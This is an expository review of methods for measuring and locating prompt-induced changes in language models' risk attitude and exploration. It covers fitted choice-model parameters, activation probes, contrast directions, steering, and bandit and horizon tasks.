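# Locating prompt-induced changes in language models' risk and exploration parameters

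## Fitted parameters, option values and directions in activation space

People increasingly ask large language models to make decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as which fund to buy, which treatment to try, or whether to keep searching or settle. The text before the problem (the *context*), such as a persona, an instruction or a framing, can make the same model cautious or reckless even when the options stay the same. Researchers describe this shift by fitting a small mathematical model to the choices made in each context and comparing the fitted parameters. Locating the shift means finding what in the network's internal activity, if anything, corresponds to the change in a parameter.

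In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose internals anyone can download and inspect), gambles such as a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. With no persona, the model compared the expected values, $10 against $5, and gambled. When told to play someone who feels fear, it declined this gamble and almost every other one in the tested range. When told to play someone angry, it gambled more, even when the sure amount was higher than the gamble's expected value. Plainer personas also change risk-taking. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a 13-question test of risk tolerance on which the lowest possible score is 13. The model averaged 44.60 when playing aggressive traders and founders, and 15.92 when playing cautious savers and retirees. To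 score that low, it must have given the safest answer to at least ten of the questions on average.

In the reasoning Tak and colleagues use to illustrate the fearful persona, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, then avoids it because the user wants to see fear. This looks more like following a rule about gambles than a change in how the model values money, so the persona may not have changed the model's attitude to risk. Distinguishing the two requires a more exact account of the choice.

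### A model of the choice

A choice model is a formula that turns a description of the options into a probability of picking each one. For a gamble that pays a prize G with probability p, against a sure amount S, a basic form is:

P(risky) = σ(τ·ΔU + b), where ΔU = p·u(G) − u(S) and u(x) = x^ρ

Here u is utility, the worth of an amount of money to the chooser, and ΔU is how much more the gamble is worth than the sure thing. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability and equals 50% at z = 0. That leaves three parameters to estimate from the choices.

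Utility curvature, ρ, sets how fast subjective value grows with money. At ρ = 1, the example gamble is worth 10 and the sure payment is worth 5, so the model should take the gamble. At ρ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the sure payment about 2.24, so the model should decline. The two options are worth the same at ρ ≈ 0.77. For gains, a model with ρ below 1 is risk-averse, and one with ρ above 1 is risk-seeking.

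Choice sensitivity, τ, sets how steeply the probability of gambling changes with ΔU. With ρ = 1, ΔU is 5 in the gamble's favor, so the probability of gambling is 99% at τ = 1 but only 62% at τ = 0.1. A persona that only made choices noisier would therefore make a model seem more willing to take risks if it usually declines gambles, and less willing if it usually accepts them.

Choice bias, b, is a constant push towards or away from gambling, whatever the gamble is worth. With ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1 unchanged, setting b to −1 lowers the probability of gambling to 38%, even though the model still assigns the gamble twice the value of the sure amount.

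A single question cannot separate τ, ρ and b. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures a persona's effect as the change in log-odds between two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as stated risk tolerance. In the formula above, the log-odds are τ·ΔU + b, and ΔU depends on ρ, so a change in any of the three could produce the same shift. Varying the stakes helps separate them. At ρ = 0.5, a 10% gamble needs a prize 100 times the sure amount, whether that is $500 against $5 or $50,000 against $500. With a bias of −1, τ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the gamble instead needs $10 of extra expected value at any stakes, which is large relative to $5 but small relative to $500.

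Even with a good spread of gambles, ρ remains somewhat ambiguous. Tak and colleagues also fitted a weighting function that lets the chooser treat a stated 10% as more or less than 10%. Under the fear prompt, ρ fell, and the fitted weights fell so far that even high probabilities counted for little, so either change could account for the refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) adds that economic models often use a single parameter for both disliking risk and getting less value from each additional unit of the good. In its tests, which used no personas, recent models mostly chose close to expected value, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious.

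Economists built this kind of formula for people, whose utilities nobody can observe. It fits the machinery of a language model unusually well, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. At the standard sampling setting, the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" equal the gap between their two logits. So the quantity that an economist has to infer from many choices can be read off a single run. Buchanan and Foster regress that gap on the differences in return and risk between two portfolios. The slopes give a sensitivity and a risk parameter, and the constant captures a pull towards whichever option comes first. (That pull is not the same as b. Presenting every pair in both orders separates the two.)

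The match guarantees the form of the model, but not that its measurements are stable. In the same study, moving an option within the menu or adding a plainly worse third option changed the strength of preference between the original two. Wang and colleagues similarly object that many studies interpret fitted parameters without first checking the fit. Their best utility model predicted about 94% of unseen choices by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those by a distilled reasoning model. Since guessing would get half right, a value of ρ for the reasoning model would not mean much.

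### What holds still and what moves

A fitted parameter is a single number for a whole block of choices, while other quantities in a decision change from one trial to the next. The difference is clearest in experiments where the chooser has to learn. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), copies of Llama-3.3-70B foraged at one of nine locations. Each step forward raised both the reward and the chance of a predator attack, which the model had to learn from experience. The fit gives each agent one learning rate and one risk curvature, which was far higher under a risk-seeking persona than under a risk-averse one. The agent's estimate of the danger at a location, however, changes after an attack and again after a safe harvest. This estimate is a *trial-varying variable*, and so is the location's value, which depends on it. In exploration, the model's uncertainty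 about an option also changes as evidence comes in, while the weight it gives to uncertainty in general could be a fitted parameter.

A person's risk attitude might depend on some lasting property of the brain, but a prompt cannot make a lasting change to a language model because it leaves the weights, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged. If a persona sets a "parameter", the network must either carry it forward in its activations (the temporary values it computes while reading the text) or recompute it from the prompt at every choice.

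*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which of these happens. The researchers described a user with a high or low appetite for risk and no preference about colour, then asked five open-weight models whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. Switching the risk description shifted the colour choices. The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position in the text draws on earlier ones. Blocking attention from the options and the answer to the risk description reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88% across several kinds of question. Blocking it from the neighbouring "no preference" clause to the risk description gave no reliable reduction. Completely blocking attention from the options and the answer to the risk description also removed nearly all of the persona's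 intended effect on risky choices.

So in these models the persona seems to act mainly when the network rereads it to compare the options. The network could still have something like a risk or exploration parameter, because computing the same number afresh on every trial produces the same behavior as storing it. But the number may not exist anywhere in the network until the options have appeared, which affects where to look for it.

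### Four tools for looking inside

These language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of a few thousand numbers for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, called the *residual stream*, computes an update and adds it back. Researchers looking for a representation of risk mostly search the residual stream.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from these vectors. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained one on Gemma-3-27B to predict how much the model favours a given task. On unseen tasks, its predictions correlated at about 0.87 with utilities fitted to the model's own choices. Accurate predictions show that the vectors contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

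A *contrast direction* is the mean activation over one set of inputs minus the mean over another. For example, the two sets could be the same gambles under a bold persona and under a cautious one. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a score for how "bold" it looks. The direction includes every average difference between the two sets, even those unrelated to boldness.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. It tests for causation, whereas a probe finds only correlation, and a direction can correlate with a behavior without causing it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found that steering Gemma-2-9B along the difference between risk words and safety words barely changed its gambling, while steering along a direction aligned with the model's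 own choices did change it.

### Three readings of a contrast direction

Researchers can compute a direction by subtracting activations under a cautious persona from activations under a bold one. The direction will separate the two contexts because it was computed from the difference between them, so this separation doesn't establish what the direction represents.

The direction may be *parameter-like*, meaning that it does roughly the same job in the network as ρ does in the formula. If so, its score should stay steady from gamble to gamble under one persona. Across personas, including mild ones, the score should rise in step with the fitted ρ. Adding the direction to the activations should change the refitted ρ but leave τ and b roughly the same. Tak and colleagues report something close to this last effect for directions built from emotional text. ρ moved gradually as they steered harder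 towards fear, whereas softening the wording of a fear prompt did not reliably weaken its effect.

The direction may instead encode *prompt content*, such as the persona's vocabulary, topic or tone. A steady score across trials does not test this reading, because the persona's text also stays the same. Changing the wording does. If the reading is right, the score should differ between two paraphrases that produce the same choices, and it should respond to bold-sounding text that does not affect choices. Steering should also change how the model talks more than what it picks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Directions built from personality descriptions, such as "risk-seeking and bold", shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. A correlation with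 choices across prompts does not rule out this reading. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction that separated two financial contexts in a Gemma model also tracked the size of the model's wagers, but steering along it did not change the median wager.

The remaining possibility is *altered value estimates*. The direction would then represent how much each option seems to be worth to the model, so its score should vary with that value across options within a single context. Gilg and colleagues' probe behaves this way for tasks. It scores benign tasks above harmful ones under the default assistant persona, and the order reverses under an evil persona. Adding the direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's raised the model's chance of choosing the first task to about 99%.

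The parameter-like and value readings can both be true. In the formula, a gamble is worth as much as a sure payment of p^(1/ρ) × G, so changing ρ shifts the value of every gamble, but by different amounts. The three gambles below all have an expected value of $10.

| Gamble | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 1 | Worth at ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $21.54 |
| 50% chance of $20 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $12.60 |
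| 80% chance of $12.50 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $10.77 |

If a network represented ρ and used it, the option values it computed later would also change. A contrast direction could pick up either the change in ρ or the change in values. Averaging makes the two harder to tell apart. A cautious persona lowers the value of all three gambles, so the difference in means includes a general drop in value that looks like one steady signal, even though the drop is $9 for the long shot and $2 for the near-certainty.

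Single trials can distinguish a parameter from an option value. Under a fixed persona, a parameter-like score should be about the same for all three rows of the table, while a value score should vary as the rows do. Timing also helps if the signal is present before any gamble appears, because it then cannot be the value of that gamble. A signal that appears only afterwards could be either a value or a parameter that the network computes late.

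Steering should also distinguish a value direction from one that acts like ρ. Adding a value direction at the gamble's tokens might raise every gamble's utility by the same amount. The log-odds of choosing the gamble would then rise by a constant, and refitting would give a higher b with ρ unchanged. A direction that acts like ρ has to change the log-odds far more for the 10% chance of $100 than for the 80% chance of $12.50.

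## Measuring a change in risk attitude between prompts

Any claim that a direction acts like ρ depends on comparing values of ρ fitted with and without that direction. Researchers therefore need a behavioral test that can distinguish a change in ρ from a change in τ or b before they look inside the network. The choice of gambles affects whether the test can do this much more than the statistical analysis does.

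### Choosing and presenting the gambles

A choice is most informative about the parameters when the model could plausibly pick either option. If a model declines a gamble 50 times out of 50, the data show only that it values the gamble clearly less than the sure amount. The gambles should therefore fall on both sides of the point of indifference in every context. A set that produces mixed choices under a bold persona may produce only refusals under a cautious one, as happened with the fear prompts of Tak and colleagues. A small pilot under each persona can find the useful range. The gambles from all these ranges should then be combined into one set and used in every context, so that a difference in the fits cannot come from a difference in the questions.

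Another problem is that very consistent choices make τ hard to estimate. Mikaelson and colleagues offered frontier models a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. Across their tests, most frontier models switched abruptly from always gambling to always taking the sure amount. Data like these place the indifference point between two neighboring amounts, but any large value of τ fits them equally well.

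With open-weight models, a researcher can read the log-odds directly, and these can change even when the sampled answer stays the same. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi asked models to choose between a $200 flight taking five hours and a $350 flight taking two, and varied the number of line breaks after the question. Gemma 4 31B's log-odds varied over a range of 5.19, but it never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, so counting answers would have shown no change.

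If L is the log-odds of answering "A", the choice formula becomes:

L = s·(τ·ΔU + b) + c

The variable s is +1 when the gamble is option A and −1 when it is option B, and c is the model's preference for the letter A. If the gamble is always option A, b and c can't be estimated separately, and a persona that changed only the model's preference for a letter would seem to have changed its attitude to gambling. Making the gamble option A half the time and option B the other half separates the two effects. A preference for the first option can be separated in the same way.

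These effects can also occur in larger models. In Mikaelson and colleagues' test, swapping the order moved Claude Opus 5's indifference point by 0.95 tokens on a gamble with an expected value of 10. It made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

### How curvature, sensitivity and bias trade off

One hypothetical chooser has curved utility and no bias for or against gambling (ρ = 0.5, τ = 1, b = 0). Another has linear utility and a bias against gambling (ρ = 1, τ = 0.1, b = −2.4).

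Both choosers pick between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $36. For the first chooser, ΔU is 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, which gives log-odds of gambling of −1. For the second, ΔU is 50 − 36 = 14, which gives log-odds of 1.4 − 2.4 = −1. Both gamble 27% of the time.

| Gamble | Sure amount | Curved utility (ρ = 0.5, τ = 1, b = 0) | Bias against gambling (ρ = 1, τ = 0.1, b = −2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $16 | 73% | 73% |
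| 50% chance of $100 | $25 | 50% | 52% |
| 50% chance of $100 | $36 | 27% | 27% |
| 50% chance of $400 | $144 | 12% | 96% |
| 10% chance of $500 | $36 | 2% | 27% |

The first three rows show that asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps to tell the two choosers apart. For any sure amount between $16 and $36, they differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, while sampling error near the middle of the range is about 7 points with 50 answers per question. Offering a series of sure amounts against one fixed gamble is a common way to measure risk attitude. It locates the indifference point well (about $25 for one chooser and $26 for the other), which may be enough for comparing two models. But it can't show which parameter a persona changed, whereas quadrupling the stakes or making a win less likely reveals the changed parameter almost immediately.

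The two values of τ also differ tenfold, although the choosers respond almost identically to the first three questions. Raising the sure amount from $16 to $36 changes utility by 2 when ρ is 0.5 and by 20 when ρ is 1, so the chooser with the lower ρ needs a larger τ to behave the same way. A persona that lowered ρ could therefore raise the fitted τ without making the model more consistent.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) address an exact version of this problem in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their model gives weights to money, equality and the environment. Multiplying all the weights by some number and dividing the sensitivity by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. For gambles, dividing every utility by the utility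 of the largest prize fixes the scale in a similar way. In the first three rows of the table, this makes both sensitivities equal to 10.

However, varying the stakes assumes that one ρ describes the model at all of them. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 treated such a gamble as worth about 5% less than its expected value at $10, and roughly 15% less at $10 million. Under u(x) = x^ρ, this discount should be the same percentage at all stakes, and no positive ρ can make it larger than about 13% for these gambles. A fixed bias against gambling doesn't explain the results either, because it should matter less as the stakes grow. So the power curve is the wrong shape for these models. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of expected value throughout, which is mildly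 encouraging for work on open-weight models.

### A baseline and a persona that says almost nothing

Comparing a bold persona with a cautious one shows that the model's risk attitude differs between them, but not whether the bold one made the model bolder or the cautious one made it more careful. A baseline with no persona distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show whether a change came from the persona's content or would have happened with any persona.

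In Mohammadi's flight question, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915 with no persona. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer." lowered this to 0.562, a fall of about 2.1 in log-odds, even though the sentence contains no information about income, taste or hurry, and most people who book flights are consumers. This was a single question about flights, not a gamble, so the size of the effect may not carry over to risk tasks. But a study of risk that compared a mildly cautious persona only with no persona could easily report an effect of this kind as caution. Comparing each persona with an uninformative one of similar length and grammar guards against this mistake.

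The rest of the prompt matters too. Adding five blank lines after the same question lowered the probability to 0.593, nearly as far as the consumer sentence did. Mohammadi also tested a classic framing cue on another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, by putting "only" before the lower price. In the original wording, the cue made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Across 1,024 wordings of the question, made by combining ten small edits, the cue raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248.

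The edits also changed the response to price. Raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 changed the log-odds by −3.25 with the original wording and by −2.50 with all ten edits. In a choice model, this would look like a fall in sensitivity.

One wording per context is therefore too few. Wang and colleagues wrote five wordings for each of their neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts and averaged the scores. Fitting each wording separately is more informative, because the spread among wordings of the same context shows how large a difference between contexts must be to be meaningful.

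The indifference points of the newest frontier models often vary far less. The November 2026 benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues includes 37 rewordings of one gamble and 31 versions with an added sentence, such as a statement that a financial advisor will review the answer. After the researchers left out the most variable fifth of the versions, the indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 each varied by less than a hundredth of a token. Claude Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens, both for rewordings and for added sentences.

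They suggest that the steadier models calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. That would make these models easy to measure on plain gambles. Their choices might still be less steady under a persona, because a persona may give them a reason to stop maximizing expected value.

### Fitting the model and checking it

The usual method is to fit each context separately by finding the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Wang and colleagues instead estimated a range of plausible values for each parameter, partly because a search for the single best value can get stuck on one that is better than nearby values but not the best overall. The ranges also help show when the data cannot separate ρ from b, because both will then be wide and the plausible values of ρ and b will rise or fall together.

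Before interpreting any utility function, Wang and colleagues also tried many families, including linear, power and quadratic curves and the value function of prospect theory (a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities). The best family varied between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, with and without instruction tuning, it was one closely related to the power curve. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was one that values a gamble as a whole rather than outcome by outcome. Many of the best-fitting functions lacked the diminishing returns that economists usually assume. Yet under a neutral prompt, all six models had similar scores on the risk questionnaire, between 22.72 and 27.84.

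A comparison between prompts should use the same family in both contexts, and that family has to predict well in both. If the best family is chosen separately for each context, the two families may differ. Their parameters would then have different meanings, so subtracting one from the other would not be useful. If no single family predicts well in both contexts, the comparison should use indifference points instead.

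Researchers have to test a fitted model's predictions on gambles they didn't use to fit it. Abels and colleagues keep all repetitions of a scenario together when splitting the data, so the model is never tested on a question it was fitted to. A poor model can also have a high percentage of correct predictions. If a cautious persona declines 95% of gambles, a formula that always predicts refusal will be right 95% of the time. Abels and colleagues therefore also score the probability that the fitted model gave to each choice, and check whether choices given a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time.

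This study concerns social dilemmas, but it has the clearest treatment of decision errors. Three open-weight models played games in which they could keep tokens or contribute them, under 24 personas with different priorities. Besides preferences, the researchers estimated sensitivity, a tendency to repeat the last action, two forms of short-sighted planning, and a lapse rate (how often the model chooses at random). Each game had 500 scenarios. The models played 100 of them ten times each, which helps measure noise, and the other 400 once, which gives more varied trade-offs.

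Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming nearly perfect decisions. It also did better than fixing the preferences at each persona's intended values and fitting only the errors. So the models' priorities had departed from the instructions, and errors alone didn't explain the difference. To compare two risk personas in the same way, a researcher can fit both contexts together, letting only ρ differ between them, then only τ, then only b, and see which version best predicts new choices.

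Small differences between personas were hard to recover. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third and one half produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Estimates also varied by game, with a persona meant to care only about the environment (an intended weight of 1) estimated at 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Abels and colleagues used one wording per persona, so the phrasing may explain some of the departures from the intended values.

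*Parameter recovery* tests the measuring procedure itself, and it needs no language model:

1. Choose known values of ρ, τ and b, ideally close to those fitted in each context.
2. Simulate choices from the formula, using the same gambles and the same number of repetitions as the real experiment.
3. Fit the simulated choices with the same code.
4. Repeat many times and compare the estimates with the values that produced the data.

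For a study of personas, the most useful parameter-recovery test varies one parameter at a time. If simulated choosers differ only in τ but their fitted values of ρ also differ, then a fitted difference in ρ of that size between personas is not evidence that the prompt changed ρ. Good recovery shows that the experiment could measure the parameters if the formula were right. Checking whether the formula describes the model well requires testing its predictions on new choices.

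### Eight personas in a foraging task

Okada and colleagues wrote eight short personas and ran 50 copies of Llama-3.3-70B under each. Every copy played 120 rounds of the foraging game, half against a more dangerous predator and half against a less dangerous one. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. An attack deducted 10 points. The prompt listed the payoffs and all the earlier rounds.

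In the fitted formula, the value of location x is:

Q(x) = V(x)·r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x))·10^θ

Here r(x) is the reward and V(x) is the estimated chance of not being attacked. The exponent θ corresponds to ρ and applies to losses as well as gains. After each round, V moves towards the observed outcome. The learning rate sets how far it moves, and a generalization parameter sets how much the estimates for other locations move with it. The researchers rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and fixed the sensitivity at 5 instead of estimating it.

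| Persona (paraphrased) | θ | Learning rate | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean towards safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The best choice has the highest average payoff (kept as "averse") | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward justifies it | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally (kept as "neutral") | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
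| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean bold (kept as "risky") | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean bold | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Risks for large rewards are worthwhile; go for the bold option | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Five of the personas range from very cautious to very bold. Across the 250 agents given these personas, θ rose with the persona's boldness, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The three personas that the researchers kept for later experiments have well-separated values of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40. A separate run of 100 agents with no persona gave 0.65, close to the neutral persona's 0.70. So a persona clearly changes how far forward this model goes, but it is harder to say whether it changes θ in particular.

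We can learn very little from the two most cautious personas, because their agents chose location 1 in every round. The formula initially assumes that location 1 is perfectly safe, so an agent that stays there without being attacked never has reason to revise its estimates, and every learning rate fits equally well. Values of zero for θ and the learning rate also describe the behavior poorly, since the formula then gives location 1 a probability of only about 47%. Because the researchers fixed the sensitivity, the formula cannot describe an agent that makes the same choice every time.

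The search for θ had an upper limit of 1.5. The estimates for the three boldest personas are close to that limit, which may hide differences between them.

In the middle of the table, the move from "averse" to "neutral" looks like a change in risk attitude, because θ doubles while the learning rate and generalization hardly change. From "neutral" to "risky", θ doubles again, but the other two parameters fall by half. The risky persona may have made the model pay less attention to attacks, or the data may contain little evidence about learning. Given the formula's starting estimates, an agent with θ = 1.4 that never learned would prefer location 7, which is close to the risky agents' average of 7.18 in the later experiment. The risky agents did not ignore the evidence completely, since agents under every persona but the two most cautious went further forward against the less dangerous predator.

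Okada and colleagues chose this style of persona partly because, in a pilot, personas based on broad personality traits changed the learning parameters as well as θ. But in that pilot, the average learning rate varied more across their own ladder (0.10 to 0.73) than across the personality ladder (0.59 to 1.00). Part of the wider range comes from the cautious agents that never moved.

The paper reports no parameter recovery. A suitable test would simulate agents that differ only in θ (0.70 or 1.40) and check whether the fitted learning rate falls anyway. If it did, the change in learning rate could be an artifact of the fitting, and the personas might affect fewer parameters than they appear to.

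The "averse" label is also odd, because the persona's stated view is that the highest average payoff is best and that gains and losses deserve equal weight. That view should lead to a θ near 1, and the persona includes no request for caution. Its agents still played more cautiously than those with no persona. In the later experiment they earned 7.7 points a round, against 14.7 for the risky agents.

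### Personas that describe a personality

Personas can also leave out any mention of risk. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes characters through strings of adjectives, such as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" for low conscientiousness, and varies the strength of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in steps. The experimenters asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the smallest sum it would accept in place of each gamble. They fitted the parameters of prospect theory to its answers, including separate exponents for gains and losses and a parameter for loss aversion, the extra weight that losses carry.

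Without a persona, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. The exponent for gains tended to rise with the persona's openness (correlation 0.63). People who score high on openness also tend to take more risks, so the model seems to have learned a link between personality and risk that wasn't in the prompt.

The effect involved more than one parameter. Openness was also associated with a higher exponent for losses and lower loss aversion, and loss aversion changed significantly with all five traits. No persona made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains in absolute terms. The method also does not estimate choice sensitivity, so inconsistency in the stated sums could affect the estimates of the other parameters.

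In GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model, the relationship between openness and risk appetite was reversed. Risk appetite rose fairly steadily across the low levels of openness and again across the high levels, but not from the low group to the high group. Levels within a group use the same adjectives and differ only in qualifiers such as "very" and "extremely", while the adjectives themselves change between groups, for instance from "socially conservative" to "socially progressive". A smooth response to these qualifiers is therefore weak evidence of a general link between the trait and a model's risk appetite.

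### Risk attitude or obedience

Many risk personas include instructions on how to behave. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds. With a persona that had $10,000 and the goal to "avoid unnecessary risk", the model played 1.1 rounds on average. With a persona that had $50 and the goal to "take calculated risks", it played 37.4. Dubedy interprets the difference through prospect theory, suggesting that the poor player gambles because it already sees itself as losing.

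A simpler explanation is that both personas followed their instructions. Dubedy replies that the instructions did not specify how long to play or require the poor persona to label its own strategy as risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds. That is true, but an instruction can produce a large effect without specifying its size. The personas also differed in wealth, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being poor from the effect of the instruction.

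The objection also applies to fitted parameters. If a persona prompt includes an instruction to favour the bolder option and θ then rises, the fit may only measure the model's compliance with that instruction.

However, a good set of gambles should distinguish a model that is following a fixed policy from one whose attitude to risk has changed. A model that follows the rule "take the safe option" will do so however large the prize, whereas a model with a lower ρ will still gamble if the prize is large enough, and its indifference point will depend on the odds as the formula predicts. By this standard, agents with the two most cautious personas in Okada and colleagues' study seem to follow a fixed policy, because they never tried location 2, which pays four times as much as location 1. Agents with the other six personas responded to how dangerous the predator was, which a fixed rule about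 boldness would not produce.

Defenders of persona experiments can also point out that none of these eight texts mentions foraging, predators or locations, so the model had to apply a general description to a new problem and learn the dangers as it went. This answers only part of the objection, since most of the texts still tell the model what to do "when a choice involves risk". The "averse" persona supports their argument better, because the model did not do what the text said. But then the model's risk attitude can't be inferred from the wording, and the label has to come from the fit.

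Contexts that don't mention risk avoid the circularity better. The personality descriptions are one example, although their effect changed direction between two OpenAI models. In another, Mikaelson and colleagues told models to choose on behalf of a person instead of themselves, without saying whether that person liked risk. Five of nine models became more cautious. Kimi K3's indifference point fell from 9.6 to 7.8 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.5. The models had to estimate what the person would want, so Kimi K3 may have been applying a belief about people's caution that did not come from the prompt.

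A model may be following a rule even when its response is smooth and repeatable. In other scenarios from the same study, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. Some models' choices in these scenarios were far from expected value, and rewording hardly changed them. The study's tentative explanation is that the models treated the threshold as something they must not cross. A power curve fitted to those choices could give a low and very stable ρ even though the way the model values money had not changed.

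## Measuring a change in exploration between prompts

The gambles in the previous section stated their odds. Often, though, a model can only learn what its options are worth by trying them, so each choice brings information as well as a reward. A prompt could change how willing a model is to give up reward for information, and gambles with stated odds would not detect this.

### Bandit tasks and the horizon task

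The standard test is a *bandit task*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The player repeatedly chooses between two or more machines, called arms. Each arm's payouts vary around an average that the player doesn't know. Choosing the arm that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying another is exploration. In *directed exploration*, the player prefers an arm because less is known about it. In *random exploration*, the player's choices become noisier, so the player sometimes tries worse-looking arms by chance.

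The two kinds of exploration are hard to tell apart in ordinary bandit play. Players mostly choose the arm that looks better, so they learn more about it. After a few rounds, the worse-looking arm is usually also the less-known one, and a player who picks it could be exploring in either way.

The horizon task avoids this problem by controlling what the player sees first. In the version used in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017), each game starts with four forced choices. The player sees one payout from one arm and three from the other in unequal-information games, and two from each in equal-information games. The player then makes one free choice or six. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because reward and information soon become linked again.

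New information is useless in short games, where players have only one choice left, but in long games, where they have six, it can improve the next five. The increase in picks of the less-known arm from short to long games measures directed exploration. In equal-information games, an increase in picks of the worse-looking arm measures random exploration. Comparing long and short games also helps to rule out a change in risk attitude. A persona that just likes gambling may favor the less-known arm, but it should do so in short games too.

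Zajkowski and colleagues found that people's directed exploration can change without a change in their random exploration. They used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. In long games, this reduced the value players placed on information by about 4.8 points of reward, with no detectable effect on noise. A steering direction that represents directed exploration should likewise change the value placed on information without changing noise.

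### Separating a bonus from noise

A simple choice model for the first free choice is:

log-odds of choosing the less-known arm = (ΔQ + φ·ΔU) / T

ΔQ is the less-known arm's estimated reward minus the other arm's. ΔU is the difference in uncertainty between the arms (for gambles, it was the difference in utility). Here it is 1 when one arm is less known and 0 when the player has seen both equally often, so the bonus φ is the number of points the player would give up to learn about the less-known arm. T is the noise, the inverse of the choice sensitivity τ. As with gambles, a preference for the first-listed arm needs its own term.

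Suppose one prompt gives a model an information bonus (φ = 6) with moderate decision noise (T = 5), while another gives no bonus but more noise (φ = 0, T = 12.5). If the less-known arm looks 10 points worse, the log-odds of choosing it are (−10 + 6)/5 = −0.8 under the first prompt and −10/12.5 = −0.8 under the second, so the model picks it 31% of the time under both. Equal-information games can distinguish the two prompts because they remove the bonus from the formula. The log-odds of choosing an arm that looks 10 points worse are then −2 under the first prompt and −0.8 under the second.

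| Game | Choice | Bonus context | Noise context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal information, less-known arm looks 10 points worse | Less-known arm | 31% | 31% |
| Unequal information, arms look equally good | Less-known arm | 77% | 50% |
| Unequal information, less-known arm looks 10 points better | Less-known arm | 96% | 69% |
| Equal information, one arm looks 10 points worse | Worse arm | 12% | 31% |

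Counting only how often the model tried the less-known arm in games like the first row would show no difference between these prompts. The equal-information game shows the difference in noise directly. Varying ΔQ in the unequal-information games also helps distinguish a bonus from noise, because a bonus makes the less-known arm more attractive at every value of ΔQ, while noise moves every choice probability towards 50%.

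A related model, a *probit regression*, suits games in which the player chooses freely throughout:

P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as σ does. V is the difference in estimated value between the two arms, and U₁ and U₂ are the uncertainties about them. Relative uncertainty is RU = U₁ − U₂, and total uncertainty is TU = √(U₁² + U₂²). Researchers usually compute V, RU and TU from an ideal learner's estimates, and all three change after every payout.

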